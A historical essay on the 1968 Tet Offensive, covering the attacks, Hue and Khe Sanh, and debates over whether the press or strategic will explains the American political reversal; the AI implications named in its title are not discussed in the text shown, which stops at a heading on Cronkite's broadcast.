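# The 1968 Tet Offensive: how a battlefield defeat became a political victory, and what that implies for AI

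## The war in Vietnam and the attacks of 1968

The Tet Offensive was a campaign of surprise attacks on the cities, towns and military bases of South Vietnam. Communist forces began it on 30 and 31 January 1968, during the Tet lunar new year holiday, and launched further waves into September. American and South Vietnamese troops drove the attackers out of almost every place they had entered, usually within days, and inflicted heavy losses. Yet by the end of March President Lyndon Johnson had cut back the bombing of North Vietnam, offered to negotiate and announced that he would not run again. The offensive has become a standard example of a battle that one side lost but still benefited from, although historians disagree about how that happened and how far it is true.

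### The war before Tet

French colonial rule in Vietnam ended in 1954, after communist-led forces beat the French at Dien Bien Phu, and the country became two states with a demilitarised zone between them. The communist North had its capital at Hanoi, and the US-backed South had its capital at Saigon. The Politburo, the ruling party's inner committee, made the North's decisions, and by the mid-1960s its most powerful member was the party secretary, Le Duan. Asselin (2018), in *The Tide Turns in Vietnam*, describes him as a hard and impatient man who had taken power from the more moderate Ho Chi Minh in late 1963. Le Duan wanted to reunify the country soon, under his own government.

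Saigon's original enemy was the Viet Cong, southern communist insurgents who were formally the armed forces of the National Liberation Front. Hanoi directed and supplied them, and later sent North Vietnamese army regulars to fight beside them. Men and equipment came down the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of routes through Laos and Cambodia. The communist forces faced the South Vietnamese army, the Americans and smaller contingents from South Korea, Australia, New Zealand and Thailand.

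According to *The Tet Offensive* (2024), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press history of the war, Washington wanted a free and non-communist South Vietnam that would hold back communist influence. This did not require conquering the North. In *Remarks on Decision not to Seek Re-Election* (1968), Johnson denied that the United States had ever sought "the annihilation of the enemy" and said it wanted Hanoi to recognise that it could not take the South by force.

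For years the Americans had pursued this aim with advisers and air support, but these were not enough. By August 1964, Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, were worried that South Vietnam was losing to the Viet Cong, according to the Navy Department Library's *Tonkin Gulf Crisis, August 1964*. That month, after a naval clash with North Vietnam and a second reported incident, Congress passed a resolution that gave Johnson, in the words of the Miller Center's *The Tonkin Gulf Resolution*, "a broad mandate to wage war". The events that led to the resolution remain controversial.

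The situation on the ground kept getting worse. *Buying Time, 1965–1966*, a US Army history pamphlet, reports that in January 1965 insurgents controlled nearly half of the South's countryside and almost a third of its people, with regiment-sized units threatening Saigon. The first American ground combat troops, a brigade of marines, came ashore near Da Nang in March. A month later Johnson authorised offensive operations, and by the end of the year more than 184,000 American troops were in the country.

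General William Westmoreland led American forces in Vietnam as head of Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV), the American headquarters in Saigon. An early plan had kept American troops close to a few enclaves. The VVA Veteran, a veterans' magazine, reports that Westmoreland was not satisfied with this and wanted a force that could go out and hit hard. He got that force and used it for a strategy of attrition, which meant killing enemy soldiers faster than the enemy could replace them until the enemy gave up. Large American units searched for Viet Cong and North Vietnamese formations to destroy. Westmoreland looked forward to a "crossover point" at which enemy losses would exceed new recruits and reinforcements. To succeed, attrition ultimately had to break Hanoi's political will, meaning its readiness to continue the war despite the losses.

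At a conference in Honolulu in February 1966, the Johnson administration set MACV the goal of bringing 60 percent of South Vietnam's population under protection within the year. But the Vietnam War Commemoration's *1966 Honolulu Conference* also records that McNamara and the other senior officials present accepted Westmoreland's view that defeating communist troops in battle had to come first for the time being. According to a letter to Johnson in the State Department's Office of the Historian collection, MACV's intelligence staff estimated the enemy's permanent losses for 1966 at about 96,000, counting the dead, the seriously wounded, prisoners and defectors.

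None of this had decided the war by the middle of 1967. Hanoi kept sending men south, and the Viet Cong still controlled the countryside in many areas. The number of Americans killed in action had passed 2,300 in 1965 and 17,000 by the end of 1967. Many Americans concluded that the war was a stalemate. Westmoreland disagreed, and the administration spent the autumn assuring the public that the United States was winning.

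Hanoi's leaders also saw the war as deadlocked. They judged it by what they called the "balance of forces", which in Asselin's account had not shifted after nearly two years of fighting the Americans. Their troops had held their own against a better-equipped enemy but suffered heavy losses, and the war showed no sign of ending.

### The plan and the border battles

In 1967, over the objections of some of its leaders, Hanoi adopted a plan to break the deadlock, which it called the general offensive and general uprising. Communist forces would attack cities all over the South at once, aiming mainly at Saigon's army and administration, and the shock would set off a popular revolt against the Saigon government. The Americans would then have to leave because they would have no ally left to fight for.

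According to *The Tet Offensive*, General Van Tien Dung, who planned the campaign, assumed that the South Vietnamese army would not fight if hit hard. He also believed that the population had no loyalty to President Nguyen Van Thieu and would rise if it had the chance, and that soldiers and civilians alike despised the Americans and would turn on them. If the revolt did not come, or did not bring down the government, he expected fresh attacks over the following months to wear the enemy down and lead to either victory or a negotiated settlement.

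The date helped the attackers because many South Vietnamese soldiers and policemen would be on leave. Vietnamese families return to their ancestral homes at Tet, and both sides had kept a truce in earlier years.

The first attacks came in remote country along the borders with Laos and Cambodia. In September, North Vietnamese guns shelled the marine outpost at Con Thien, just below the demilitarised zone. In October, communist regiments attacked Song Be and Loc Ninh, north of Saigon. The worst of these battles was around Dak To in the Central Highlands, where three weeks of fighting killed 262 Americans and between 1,200 and 1,600 North Vietnamese. Dung wanted the attacks to draw American troops away from the populated areas, raise American casualties and give his men practice.

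The border attacks went badly for the North Vietnamese. American units flew in, beat them off and flew back, so the cities were not left uncovered for long. A North Vietnamese colonel, Tran Van Doc, later called the series "useless and bloody". But the attacks had drawn Westmoreland's attention to the borders, and much of it stayed there.

Meanwhile, the real preparations for the attacks continued. New AK-47 rifles and rockets came down the trail by truck, ox cart and bicycle. Some soldiers slipped into the cities posing as merchants or as relatives visiting for the holiday. Weapons reached sympathisers' houses under loads of food or in the coffins of fake funeral processions. To keep the plan secret, commanders told each level only what it needed to know, and many troops did not learn the day or hour of the attack until very late.

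### Khe Sanh

Khe Sanh was a marine base among jungle-covered hills in the far north-west of South Vietnam, about 7 miles from Laos and 14 miles south of the demilitarised zone. It overlooked a crossroads of infiltration routes, and Westmoreland saw it as the natural place to block the way into the two northernmost provinces. By late December American intelligence knew that two North Vietnamese divisions were heading for it. On 21 January 1968 they began shelling the base heavily. Some 20,000 North Vietnamese troops surrounded about 6,000 defenders.

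Khe Sanh clearly resembled Dien Bien Phu, another remote base in the hills. Westmoreland was sure that the enemy's main offensive had begun. He ordered a massive bombing campaign, Operation Niagara II, against suspected enemy positions around the base, and sent the 1st Cavalry Division and a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division north. By the end of January, more than half of all American combat manoeuvre battalions, the infantry and armoured units that do the close fighting, were in the northernmost military region.

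The expected assault on the base itself never came, though North Vietnamese troops overran a Special Forces camp at nearby Lang Vei. Most of the siege was an artillery duel, and American aircraft dropped more than 39,000 tons of bombs and other munitions. A relief column reached the marines on 8 April, when the besiegers were already pulling out. The Americans closed the base in July.

Accounts differ on the purpose of the siege. MACV's *Command History, 1968, Volume I* (1968) treats it as a real attempt at a military and psychological victory that would have opened the road to Quang Tri city. Asselin places it among the attacks Hanoi designed to pin down American forces in remote regions while the main attack fell on their allies.

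### The attacks of 30 and 31 January

Westmoreland was worried enough by the signs in January to ask the South Vietnamese to cancel the Tet truce. Thieu feared that cancelling it would hurt his soldiers' morale and agreed only to shorten it to 36 hours, starting on the evening of 29 January.

A few hours into the truce, in the early morning of 30 January, communist troops attacked Da Nang, Nha Trang, Pleiku, Kontum and several other towns in the northern half of the country, a day earlier than planned. Asselin traces the mistake to a last-minute order from Hanoi to wait another 24 hours, which one commander did not receive. *The Tet Offensive* instead attributes it to part of the force using a lunar calendar one day off from everyone else's. Either way, the early attacks gave the other side a warning. Saigon called off the truce and the American command put its forces on alert, but many South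 Vietnamese soldiers had already gone home, and many officers in Saigon thought the attacks were a diversion from Khe Sanh.

The main assault began shortly before 3 a.m. on 31 January. About 84,000 Viet Cong and North Vietnamese troops (estimates vary a little) struck 36 of the South's 44 provincial capitals, 5 of its 6 autonomous cities, 72 of its 245 district towns and 23 airfields and bases. In several places new year firecrackers drowned out the shots, and the defenders took some time to realise what was happening. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 6 c*, a part of the Defense Department's secret history of the war, records that the offensive surprised both the American command and the American public, despite predictions of it.

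Most of the attacks followed the same pattern. Sappers, commandos who specialised in breaking through defences, went in behind a barrage of mortars and rockets. Inside, they met comrades who had slipped in earlier and local sympathisers who served as guides. Larger units followed to seize their targets, along with propaganda teams that called on the townspeople to revolt.

The communists attacked Saigon with 35 battalions. Their targets included the presidential palace, the headquarters of the South Vietnamese general staff and the air base at Tan Son Nhut. One squad captured the national radio station. It had brought a tape of Ho Chi Minh announcing the liberation of the city and calling for the uprising, but the station's staff had cut the line to the transmitter, so the tape never aired. The attackers held the building for six hours and then blew it up with themselves inside.

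The American embassy, which had opened the previous September, was one of the smallest targets of the night. Nineteen Viet Cong sappers blew a hole in the compound wall at about 2:45 a.m. and entered the grounds, but they failed to get into the main building. By 9:20 a.m. American troops had secured the compound and killed or captured all the attackers. Five Americans died.

Across most of the country, the attackers quickly took many of their assigned targets but could not hold them when South Vietnamese and American troops returned. South Vietnamese soldiers, militia and police did much of this fighting and usually cleared a town within two or three days. The first surge was over by the second week of February, except in parts of Saigon, at Khe Sanh and in Hue.

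### Hue

Hue, the old imperial capital, was a city of about 140,000 people on both banks of the Perfume River. About half of them lived in the Citadel, a walled quarter on the north bank that measured some two and a half kilometres on each side. Around 7,500 Viet Cong and North Vietnamese troops overran most of the city in the first hours of 31 January. They failed to take two places, General Ngo Quang Truong's divisional headquarters in a corner of the Citadel and the advisers' compound south of the river, which some 200 Americans held.

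US marines and South Vietnamese troops took more than three weeks to win back the rest of Hue, fighting from house to house. At first they had little help from aircraft and artillery, because the weather was bad and commanders were reluctant to shell a historic city. By the end, more than 600 American and South Vietnamese soldiers and well over 5,000 civilians had died. A large part of the city was in ruins, and most of the surviving population was homeless.

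Many of the civilians were killed outside the fighting. The occupiers had brought lists of people they considered reactionaries, and their cadres rounded these people up. In the following months, searchers found more than 2,800 bodies in mass graves around the city. Asselin attributes some 2,800 summary executions to the communist troops and includes doctors, nurses, schoolteachers and foreign missionaries among the victims, as well as soldiers and police. Investigators found that some victims had been buried alive. Captured documents and witness accounts indicate that most of the victims were executed, though the exact circumstances of each death cannot be established.

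### The missing uprising, and the later waves

The uprising did not happen in Hue or anywhere else, and the South Vietnamese army did not collapse or change sides. The attackers had counted on the townspeople to reinforce them, so they were left exposed in the cities against an enemy with far more firepower. MACV estimated that 37,000 of them were dead by the end of February, a figure some historians dispute.

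On the other side, more than 3,600 Americans and 7,600 South Vietnamese soldiers had died in action by the end of March. Johnson spoke of half a million new refugees. The South Vietnamese government and MACV had pulled troops out of the countryside to save the cities, and the programme to bring villages under government control stopped there for months.

Hanoi counted two more phases of the offensive, though Western accounts often end here. The second began on 5 May and mainly targeted Saigon and the area below the demilitarised zone. MACV called it "a weak replica of Tet", but more than 2,100 Americans died in action that month, the highest monthly total of the war. The third phase ran from 17 August to 23 September and gained no more ground than the second. By then the Viet Cong had done much of the heaviest fighting in the cities, and according to *The Tet Offensive* they never fully recovered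 from their losses.

General Creighton Abrams took over from Westmoreland, whose deputy he had been, on 3 July, before the third wave. MACV describes a new strategy at about that time, with fewer very large operations and more constant pressure on the enemy. The GPO Bookstore summary of the US Army's official history suggests less of a break. In that account, Johnson told his commanders after Tet to press on much as before, and by the autumn of 1968 the allies seemed only marginally better off than a year earlier.

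### From the assault to Johnson's speech

- **31 January 1968:** The main assault begins across South Vietnam. Sappers raid the American embassy in Saigon.
- **1 February:** The South Vietnamese police chief, Nguyen Ngoc Loan, shoots a Viet Cong prisoner through the head in a Saigon street. Eddie Adams, whose own account of the picture appears in a bibliography at Clemson University, photographs the shooting for the Associated Press.
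- **12 February:** General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, sends Johnson an assessment of a request from Westmoreland for reinforcements, in a memorandum that the Office of the Historian cites. About 11,000 marines and airborne troops soon leave for Vietnam.
- **18 February:** Communist forces attempt a smaller second round of attacks, which fails.
- **25 February:** American and South Vietnamese commanders declare Hue secure.
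- **Late February:** Wheeler brings Johnson a request for some 206,000 more troops. Johnson orders a full review of Vietnam policy under Clark Clifford, who is about to replace McNamara as defence secretary.
- **11 March:** The Senate Foreign Relations Committee opens hearings on the war.
- **12 March:** Johnson only narrowly beats Senator Eugene McCarthy, who opposes the war, in the New Hampshire primary. Senator Robert Kennedy enters the race days later.
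- **31 March:** Johnson speaks on national television. He stops the bombing over the part of North Vietnam where almost 90 percent of its people live, calls for prompt talks, announces about 13,500 support troops for the units already sent, and declares that he will neither seek nor accept his party's nomination for another term.

Hanoi agreed to talks in April, and they opened in Paris in May. On 31 October, in *The President's Address to the Nation* (1968), Johnson announced an end to all bombing of the North. Richard Nixon won the presidency that November and gradually withdrew American troops while building up the South Vietnamese army to replace them, a policy called Vietnamization. Secret negotiations began in August 1969 but did not produce the Paris agreement until January 1973. Hanoi launched another great offensive in the spring of 1972, which again fell well short of its aims and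 in which it lost more than 40,000 lives. The last American forces left after the Paris agreement, and Le Duan then launched another offensive. This time the South Vietnamese army, demoralised and short of supplies, gave up entire provinces and then collapsed. North Vietnamese troops entered Saigon on 30 April 1975. Guerrillas played little part in the victory. *Vietnam: Cease Fire to Capitulation*, a history of the war's last phase, describes an invasion by a regular army across well-defined frontiers.

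## The view that a defeat in battle broke the American will to fight

On 25 April 1975, five days before Saigon fell, Colonel Harry Summers told a Colonel Tu in Hanoi, "You know you never defeated us on the battlefield." Tu replied, "That may be so, but it is also irrelevant." Summers ran the negotiations division of the US delegation to a joint military team, and Tu headed the North Vietnamese delegation. Summers (1982) opens the introduction to *On Strategy* with this exchange and identifies the speakers in a footnote. He published the story about six years after the conversation and cites neither minutes nor any version from Tu. The conversation may well have taken place much as Summers tells it, but the wording is his, and the two men were discussing the whole war rather than Tet.

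Tu's reply is nevertheless close to what most histories say about Tet. In the standard account, the attackers lost almost everything they tried to take. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Tet* (2008) says the offensive "was defeated at every point" and also calls it the turning point of the war. The account is strongest when it explains how both can be true. American strategy rested on a promise that each battle won would bring the end of the war nearer. After nearly three years of winning battles, the Americans faced an enemy who could still strike more than a hundred places almost at once, so there was little reason to expect that winning more battles would end the war.

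### From a failed attack to an offer of talks

A lost battle does not change policy by itself, so this account depends on a chain of causes that starts before the attacks. The administration's assurances in the autumn of 1967 were part of a publicity drive known as the Success Campaign, for which Westmoreland flew home in November. According to *The Tet Offensive*, he told reporters that American troops could begin to leave "within two years or less" and that the enemy was certainly losing.

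Then the attacks came, and Americans saw the fighting in the cities on the nightly television news. In mid-February MACV reported 543 Americans killed in a single week, which *Reconsidering the 1968 Tet Offensive* gives as the highest weekly figure of the war. People who had believed the autumn's assurances now had to reconcile them with what they were seeing. Walter Cronkite, the CBS news anchor, is said to have exclaimed as the first reports arrived, "I thought we were winning the war." Many Americans concluded that no end was in sight, and some concluded that their government had lied to them. Doubt also spread to the White House, and one adviser later recalled an "air of gloom" there.

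The loss of belief changed policy through the debate over the late-February request for more troops. The New York Times published the request on 10 March, which undercut the claim of victory, because a general who had defeated his enemy should not have needed so many men. Clark Clifford's review had meanwhile let officials debate alternatives. Civilians in the Pentagon wanted to protect the population, hand more of the fighting to the South Vietnamese and seek a settlement. The Joint Chiefs wanted the reinforcements and permission to pursue the enemy into Laos and Cambodia. Clifford advised Johnson to turn the military down. The "Wise Men", senior statesmen who had earlier supported the war, told him to start de-escalating at once. Johnson then offered talks in his speech of 31 March.

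Westmoreland drew the opposite conclusion from the same battle. On 1 February he told the press that the enemy was "about to run out of steam". This was reasonable, since an army that sends its best men into a failed assault may well be weaker afterwards, and the Viet Cong were. The later waves of attacks, especially the one in May, are evidence against his view, but Johnson had made his speech before May. In March nobody in Washington could know whether Tet had been the enemy's last great effort or the first of several.

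Daddis (2018), in *The Importance of the Vietnam War's Tet Offensive*, traces one version of this account, that political defeatism undid a military victory, largely to the American officer corps, many of whose members found solace in it after 1975. Summers was one of those officers, though his book is harder on the army than that version is. He thought the army had supplied its troops and fought its battles superbly without ever working out how this would produce the political result. Clemis (2025), in *The Enduring Lessons of Vietnam*, similarly concludes that the United States lost because it put battlefield victory above the other elements of national power.

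### Why winning battles might not be enough

Summers took much of his argument from Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian general who wrote in the early nineteenth century. Clausewitz treated war as an instrument of policy. A government fights to get something, and the value of that thing determines how much it will sacrifice and for how long. In *On War*, he writes that a victor may have to overcome the enemy's army, country and will. Even if the army is destroyed and the country occupied, the war is not over until the enemy's government signs a peace or its people submit.

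Few wars continue until one side can no longer fight. Clausewitz argued that a side that could fight on may stop because it has come to see success as improbable or as requiring too much sacrifice. A weaker side can therefore win without overthrowing the stronger one, by prolonging the war until the enemy's strength and will are gradually exhausted. His example was Frederick the Great, who was never strong enough to overthrow Austria in the Seven Years' War. Frederick conserved his forces until the war had taken far more effort than the powers allied against him expected, and they made peace.

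Clausewitz advised anyone trying to wear down an enemy's will to set modest aims and mostly resist. That describes Hanoi's war before 1968 fairly well, but Tet was an all-out attack in which the attackers suffered enormous losses. If it influenced Washington, it probably did so less by increasing American losses and spending than by making success look unlikely.

Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, applied this kind of reasoning to Vietnam in *The Vietnam Negotiations* (Kissinger, 1969), a *Foreign Affairs* essay that appeared just before he joined the Nixon administration. "We fought a military war; our opponents fought a political one," he wrote. The Americans tried to destroy the enemy physically, while the enemy tried to exhaust them psychologically. Hanoi's forces started most of the engagements, so they could partly control both sides' losses. He thought the ratio of enemy to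 American dead was irrelevant, even when the figures were accurate, because Americans, fighting thousands of miles from home, would accept far fewer losses than Hanoi would on Vietnamese soil.

He also thought the army was in the wrong place. About 80 percent of American forces were in areas that held less than 4 percent of the population, chasing North Vietnamese regulars. He said Hanoi used these regulars to lure them there, as a bullfighter uses his cape.

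Kissinger agreed that Tet was an American victory in strictly military terms, but he described a political defeat that took place first in South Vietnam, a point that later versions of the standard account tend to omit. Saigon and the Americans had promised to protect people, which required them to succeed perhaps nine times in ten or better, while the Viet Cong needed only an occasional killing to carry out their threat to punish those who worked with the government. Two weeks before the attacks, Johnson had told Congress that 67 percent of South Vietnamese lived in relatively secure areas. The Viet Cong then occupied some twenty provincial capitals, the safest places in the country, and stayed long enough to execute people from prepared lists. Kissinger argued that after this, the existing strategy could not reach its goals in the time or with the number of troops that the American public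 would accept. Washington limited troop numbers for the first time, a step that led sooner or later to negotiation.

This argument is better than the claim that Tet shook Americans' nerves, because it gives them a sound reason to lose faith. Its weak point is Kissinger's assertion that Tet made villagers warier of committing themselves to Saigon. He offers no evidence of what they thought. The townspeople who ignored the call to revolt had not committed themselves to the Viet Cong either.

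*Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (Mack, 1975) turned the point about unequal losses into a general theory. Andrew Mack, a political scientist, wanted to know how poorly armed insurgents had beaten France in Indochina and Algeria, the Dutch in Indonesia and the Americans in Vietnam. He argued that insurgents cannot invade the great power's homeland, and that if they destroy its troops in the field, it can send more. They can therefore win only by destroying its political capability to keep fighting, and the nature of the war helps them do so.

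The war is total for the insurgents because they face occupation, but limited for the great power because losing would not threaten its survival. The insurgents therefore put the fighting before everything else, while the great power has to weigh it against every other use of money, conscripts and political attention. The longer the war lasts, the more people want those things back, and the quarrel over the war becomes another burden of fighting it. Mack pointed out that at the peak of the ground war the American force in Vietnam amounted to only about a quarter of one percent of the American population. Most of the country's potential strength stayed at home for political reasons.

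Mack describes Vietnam as a war on two fronts, one in the forests and mountains and a less violent but more decisive one inside American politics. More generally, a conflict may have several arenas, each with its own measure of winning, and the result in the decisive one settles the whole conflict. In Mack's theory, battles matter for their effect on the great power's politics. Only 3 percent of French forces in Indochina fought at Dien Bien Phu, yet the defeat there destroyed the French government's capacity to continue the war. He thought Tet had a similar effect despite the body counts, and he called it a major strategic defeat for the United States.

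However, he found the phrase "loss of political will" inadequate. Leaders in these wars, he wrote, give way when the balance of political forces at home leaves them no choice, not because they have a change of heart. He also thought the insurgents had to be seen as undefeated, which may be the best short explanation of how a failed attack could help them.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical war, side A loses 1,000 soldiers a month and will quit when it has lost 50,000. Side B loses 10,000 a month and will quit when it has lost 1,000,000. A kills ten enemy soldiers for each one it loses, so by body count it is winning easily. But A quits first, after 50 months, when B is only halfway to its limit.

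The number of months a side can last is its limit on losses divided by its monthly losses. B's limit is twenty times A's, so to outlast B, A must kill more than twenty of B's soldiers for each one it loses. Fighting harder helps A only if it raises that ratio.

| Invented case | A's monthly losses | B's monthly losses | A reaches its limit | B reaches its limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1,000 | 10,000 | 50 months | 100 months |
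| Both sides lose twice as many | 2,000 | 20,000 | 25 months | 50 months |
| Only B loses twice as many | 1,000 | 20,000 | 50 months | 50 months |

This captures unequal tolerance, but it treats the limits as fixed, so it can't account for a shock like Tet. Suppose A's limit depends on how likely it thinks victory is. A would accept losing 100,000 soldiers for a certain victory and puts its chances at one in two, so it will accept losing 50,000. In month 30, with 30,000 already lost, it repels a huge attack. Its losses stay at 1,000 a month, but the attack convinces A that its chances are only one in four. Its limit drops to 25,000, which it has already passed, so it quits right after winning the battle.

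The result is the same if only future losses count, provided the attack also makes the war look longer. An economist would count only future losses, because the 30,000 are gone whatever A decides, though Clausewitz counted past losses too. When A expected 20 more months of fighting, it faced 20,000 further losses for a prize it valued at 50,000, given even odds. If it now expects 60 more months, it faces 60,000 losses for a prize worth 25,000.

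The failed attack is bad news for B too, as the missing uprising was for Hanoi. If B's chances also halve, its limit falls from 1,000,000 to 500,000. But B has lost only 300,000 by month 30, so it fights on. The standard account depends on these unequal stakes, because without them Tet should have shaken Hanoi at least as badly as it shook Washington.

### Whether "will" explains anything

The main theoretical objection is that will can explain any result after the fact, because a side that quits can be said to have lost its will and one that fights on to have kept it. A writer in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about security, complains that Clausewitz made will part of his definition of war but left the word undefined. The writer also quotes the French thinker Raymond Aron, who conceded that "the will to resist cannot be measured". RAND, an American research organisation, observes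 that people thinking about how wars end can hardly resist counting tanks, troops and bodies instead.

RAND's own remedy was to model national will to fight using variables such as stakes, cohesion and popular support, and to propose ways to measure it. That helps only if the evidence is independent of the result it is used to explain. Some evidence can meet this condition. Anyone could have seen in 1965 that North Vietnam was not going to invade the United States, so Mack's difference in stakes does not depend on knowing who won.

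How a side behaves as its losses mount is also evidence. Robert McNamara wrote in his memoir, as quoted on a University of Oregon page, that American intelligence put infiltration into the South at about 35,000 men in 1965 and as many as 90,000 in 1967, while the bombing of the North intensified. The memoir came much later, but the estimates date from before Tet, and they suggest that Hanoi was both able and willing to accept greater losses. If infiltration had fallen while Hanoi still had men to send, that would have counted against the theory.

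On the American side, the best evidence is Johnson's refusal to call up the National Guard and Reserve, which the Joint Chiefs had been urging him to do. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, about half of the US armed forces were fighting in Vietnam or supporting the war by 1968, and few troops remained in reserve for other emergencies. More men were available, but Johnson was unwilling to accept the political consequences of using them. This supports Mack, but it counts against the view that Tet broke an American will that had been whole until then, because politics already partly limited what the US would commit to the war.

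Clifford later recalled asking whether the sacrifices of the war were still "commensurate with the goal", a phrase Daddis quotes. This is almost exactly Clausewitz's test, although a recollection is weaker evidence than a record made at the time.

Mack doubted that anyone could test his theory statistically, because there were too few such wars. He also admitted that it could not cover every case. The Soviet Union, with a strong security interest in Hungary and Czechoslovakia, had quickly crushed resistance there in 1956 and 1968. But Portugal provided an unplanned test of the theory. It was a dictatorship that allowed no public opposition to its wars in Africa, and it had not been defeated there. Mack argued that a long limited war would divide even a government like that, and he pointed to disputes within the Portuguese elite over whether the country's future lay in Africa or in Europe.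 In the spring of 1974, after he had finished the article, Portuguese officers overthrew their government. Within two years Portugal had given up its African colonies.

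## The view that the press and politicians threw away a victory

General Westmoreland believed that the United States won at Tet and then wasted the victory by offering talks instead of hitting a weakened enemy harder. He put much of the blame on the news media. In his memoirs, quoted in Vietnam War Commemoration's *Week of February 8*, he wrote that press and television reporting "had convinced many that the war was lost" or could not end satisfactorily. He complained of inexperienced reporters with a herd mentality, and of a new medium whose war news had to be "exclusively violent, miserable, or controversial".

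Many of his colleagues agreed. *Paper Soldiers* (Wyatt, 1989) cites a survey of generals who had served in Vietnam, in which 89 percent of respondents rated the press's performance negatively and 38 percent called it disruptive of the American effort. The survey shows how common this belief was among senior officers, but it isn't evidence that the belief was correct.

Robbins (2010) restates this case in *This Time We Win*, calling Tet "a last-ditch, desperation assault" by an enemy who saw victory slipping away. He argues that Hanoi wanted to overthrow the Saigon government and failed catastrophically, and that people who call the attacks a symbolic message understate its aims to match what it achieved. He says news reports exaggerated the scale of the attacks and the destruction, and that the press, antiwar activists, North Vietnamese propagandists and Johnson's political opponents then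 spread the impression of an American defeat.

This account holds only if the coverage misled Americans badly enough to change policy and a harder military push would have had a good chance of success. Researchers have studied the coverage closely, but there is much less evidence about the harder push because it never happened.

### Braestrup's study of the coverage

Peter Braestrup, who had led a marine rifle platoon in Korea, took over the Washington Post's Saigon bureau two weeks before the attacks. His book *Big Story* (1977) is still the source critics of the press cite most. In it he examined how nine news organisations covered the two months from the first attacks to Johnson's speech of 31 March. They were two wire services (the Associated Press and United Press International), two weekly magazines (Newsweek and Time), two newspapers (his own Post and the New York Times) and the three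 television networks. In *Interview I*, an oral history for the Johnson Library, Braestrup (1982) said he had compared what these organisations reported with what they could have known at the time, and had kept both separate from what came out only later.

Braestrup found plenty of mistakes. Early reports put the attackers inside the American embassy building, although they never got past the grounds. Don Oberdorfer, who was covering the war for the Knight newspapers, says in Smithsonian magazine's *TET: Who Won?* that the rumour in Laos was that the Viet Cong had taken the whole embassy. Braestrup's larger complaint was about proportion. In the first days, news organisations showed American and South Vietnamese troops in desperate trouble, and they never covered the counter-attack as dramatically. They also made the war look almost entirely American, though South Vietnamese troops did much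 of the fighting. He thought television was far worse than print, and that Newsweek overdid its coverage of Khe Sanh in March. He called the overall result "a portrait of defeat for the allies".

He attributed this mostly to how journalists worked. Only about sixty of the several hundred accredited reporters had been spending at least a quarter of their time in the field. The Post had two American reporters in Saigon when the attacks began, and they were soon too tired to think beyond the day's story.

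Some people who cite Braestrup claim more than he did. He found no consistent political slant in the news columns of the Post or the New York Times, though he did see one at Newsweek. "The biases were journalistic," he said. He also did not claim to have shown that the coverage turned the public against the war. *Big Story* has a chapter on public opinion, but he said of how the public reacted to the press, "We don't know." He accepted that for the first month reporters lacked the evidence to call Tet a defeat for Hanoi. He thought they should have withheld judgment, but many implied an American disaster.

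By 1982 he had come to see Johnson as the main reason the press "kind of fell apart at Tet". Johnson knew something big was coming and did not tell the public. When it came, he gave one quick press conference and left most of the explaining to his cabinet secretaries and his ambassador and general in Saigon. Reporters wanted to know what he would do about the crisis, but he gave them no clear answer for two months, and his critics filled the gap.

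Braestrup contrasted this with 1972, when Richard Nixon answered Hanoi's spring offensive with bombers and mines and the coverage did not break down. The comparison is suggestive, but the president was not the only difference. By Braestrup's own account, the Post had about five people in Vietnam in 1972, and they were covering a conventional campaign rather than simultaneous attacks on a hundred towns. Air & Space Forces Magazine agrees that sensational and mistaken reports misled the public, but holds the White House, the Pentagon and MACV equally at fault because their own inept words and actions made those reports believable.

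### Later checks of what journalists reported

Daniel Hallin, a communications scholar, tested the wider idea that a hostile press had undermined the war. His book *The "Uncensored War"* (1986) used all the New York Times coverage from 1961 to 1965 and a sample of several hundred television reports, dated from August 1965 to the ceasefire of January 1973 in a review of the book (Los Angeles Times, *The Uncensored War*). It concluded that the media stayed close to official views and grew more critical only as officials, soldiers and the public did. Hallin called the media "more followers than leaders" in an interview (Oxford Research Group, *The Media and War*, 2018). His newspaper material stops in 1965, however, so it does not cover how the papers reported Tet.

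Critics of the press are right that television coverage changed during the offensive. According to Delli Carpini's *Vietnam and the Press* (1990), journalists editorialised in about 6 percent of television stories on Vietnam before Tet, 20 percent during its two months and 10 percent afterwards. Vivid scenes of casualties and ruined towns were four times as frequent during Tet as in the rest of the war. Even then, four stories in five contained no editorial comment, and the destruction shown in the towns was real.

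Over the whole war, television showed much less blood than people remember. Isaacs (2025), in *A 50-year Retrospective*, cites a count in which only 76 of more than 2,300 television reports from August 1965 to August 1970, about 3 percent, showed heavy fighting with visible dead or wounded. The political scientist Scott Althaus says in the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Did news coverage turn Americans against the Vietnam War?* that the newsreels of the Second World War and Korea were far more disturbing. Cinema audiences watched the Second World War newsreels without turning against that war.

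William Hammond, who wrote the US Army's own account, did not side with Westmoreland. His *Public Affairs* (1988) and a second volume (1996) trace years of quarrels between reporters and officers. Isaacs notes that most of these were about late, incomplete or inaccurate information, and hardly any were about the rights and wrongs of the war. According to HistoryNet, Hammond judged that press reports were more accurate than official statements.

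Edwin Moïse, writing in HistoryNet, reviewed what journalists said about Tet and found that few named a military winner while the fighting went on. Those who named an early loser tended to pick the communists. The columnist Joseph Alsop wrote on 19 February that the attack on the cities had been "on balance a disaster" for the communists. A New York Times editorial on 11 March called American policy bankrupt but described the result as a stand-off. Many journalists did quickly decide that the communists had won a political victory. Moïse agrees that the embassy raid got far too much attention, but he thinks this probably made Tet look smaller than it was, because it drew attention from longer and bloodier battles elsewhere.

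This is strong evidence against Robbins's claim that people at the time widely saw Tet as a military defeat for the United States. It is weaker evidence against Braestrup, who wrote about the stories' combined impression. A network could report that the enemy had failed and then show marines in Hue gaining fifty yards a day. Delli Carpini describes reporters passing on official optimism in a tone that encouraged disbelief.

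Reporters had some reason to disbelieve it, and their earlier mistakes had often favoured the American side. Wyatt read more than 1,800 articles on three other battles in six American newspapers. On 17 November 1967 the Nashville Tennessean reported that American guns had forced the enemy to flee from Dak To, and the Chicago Tribune ran a similar headline. Two days later an American battalion began its assault on Hill 875, where the enemy cut it off for three days. Reporters produced both the false victory at Dak To and the exaggerated crisis at Tet by working too fast from partial information, which supports Braestrup's explanation better than Westmoreland's.

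### Cronkite's broadcast of 27 February

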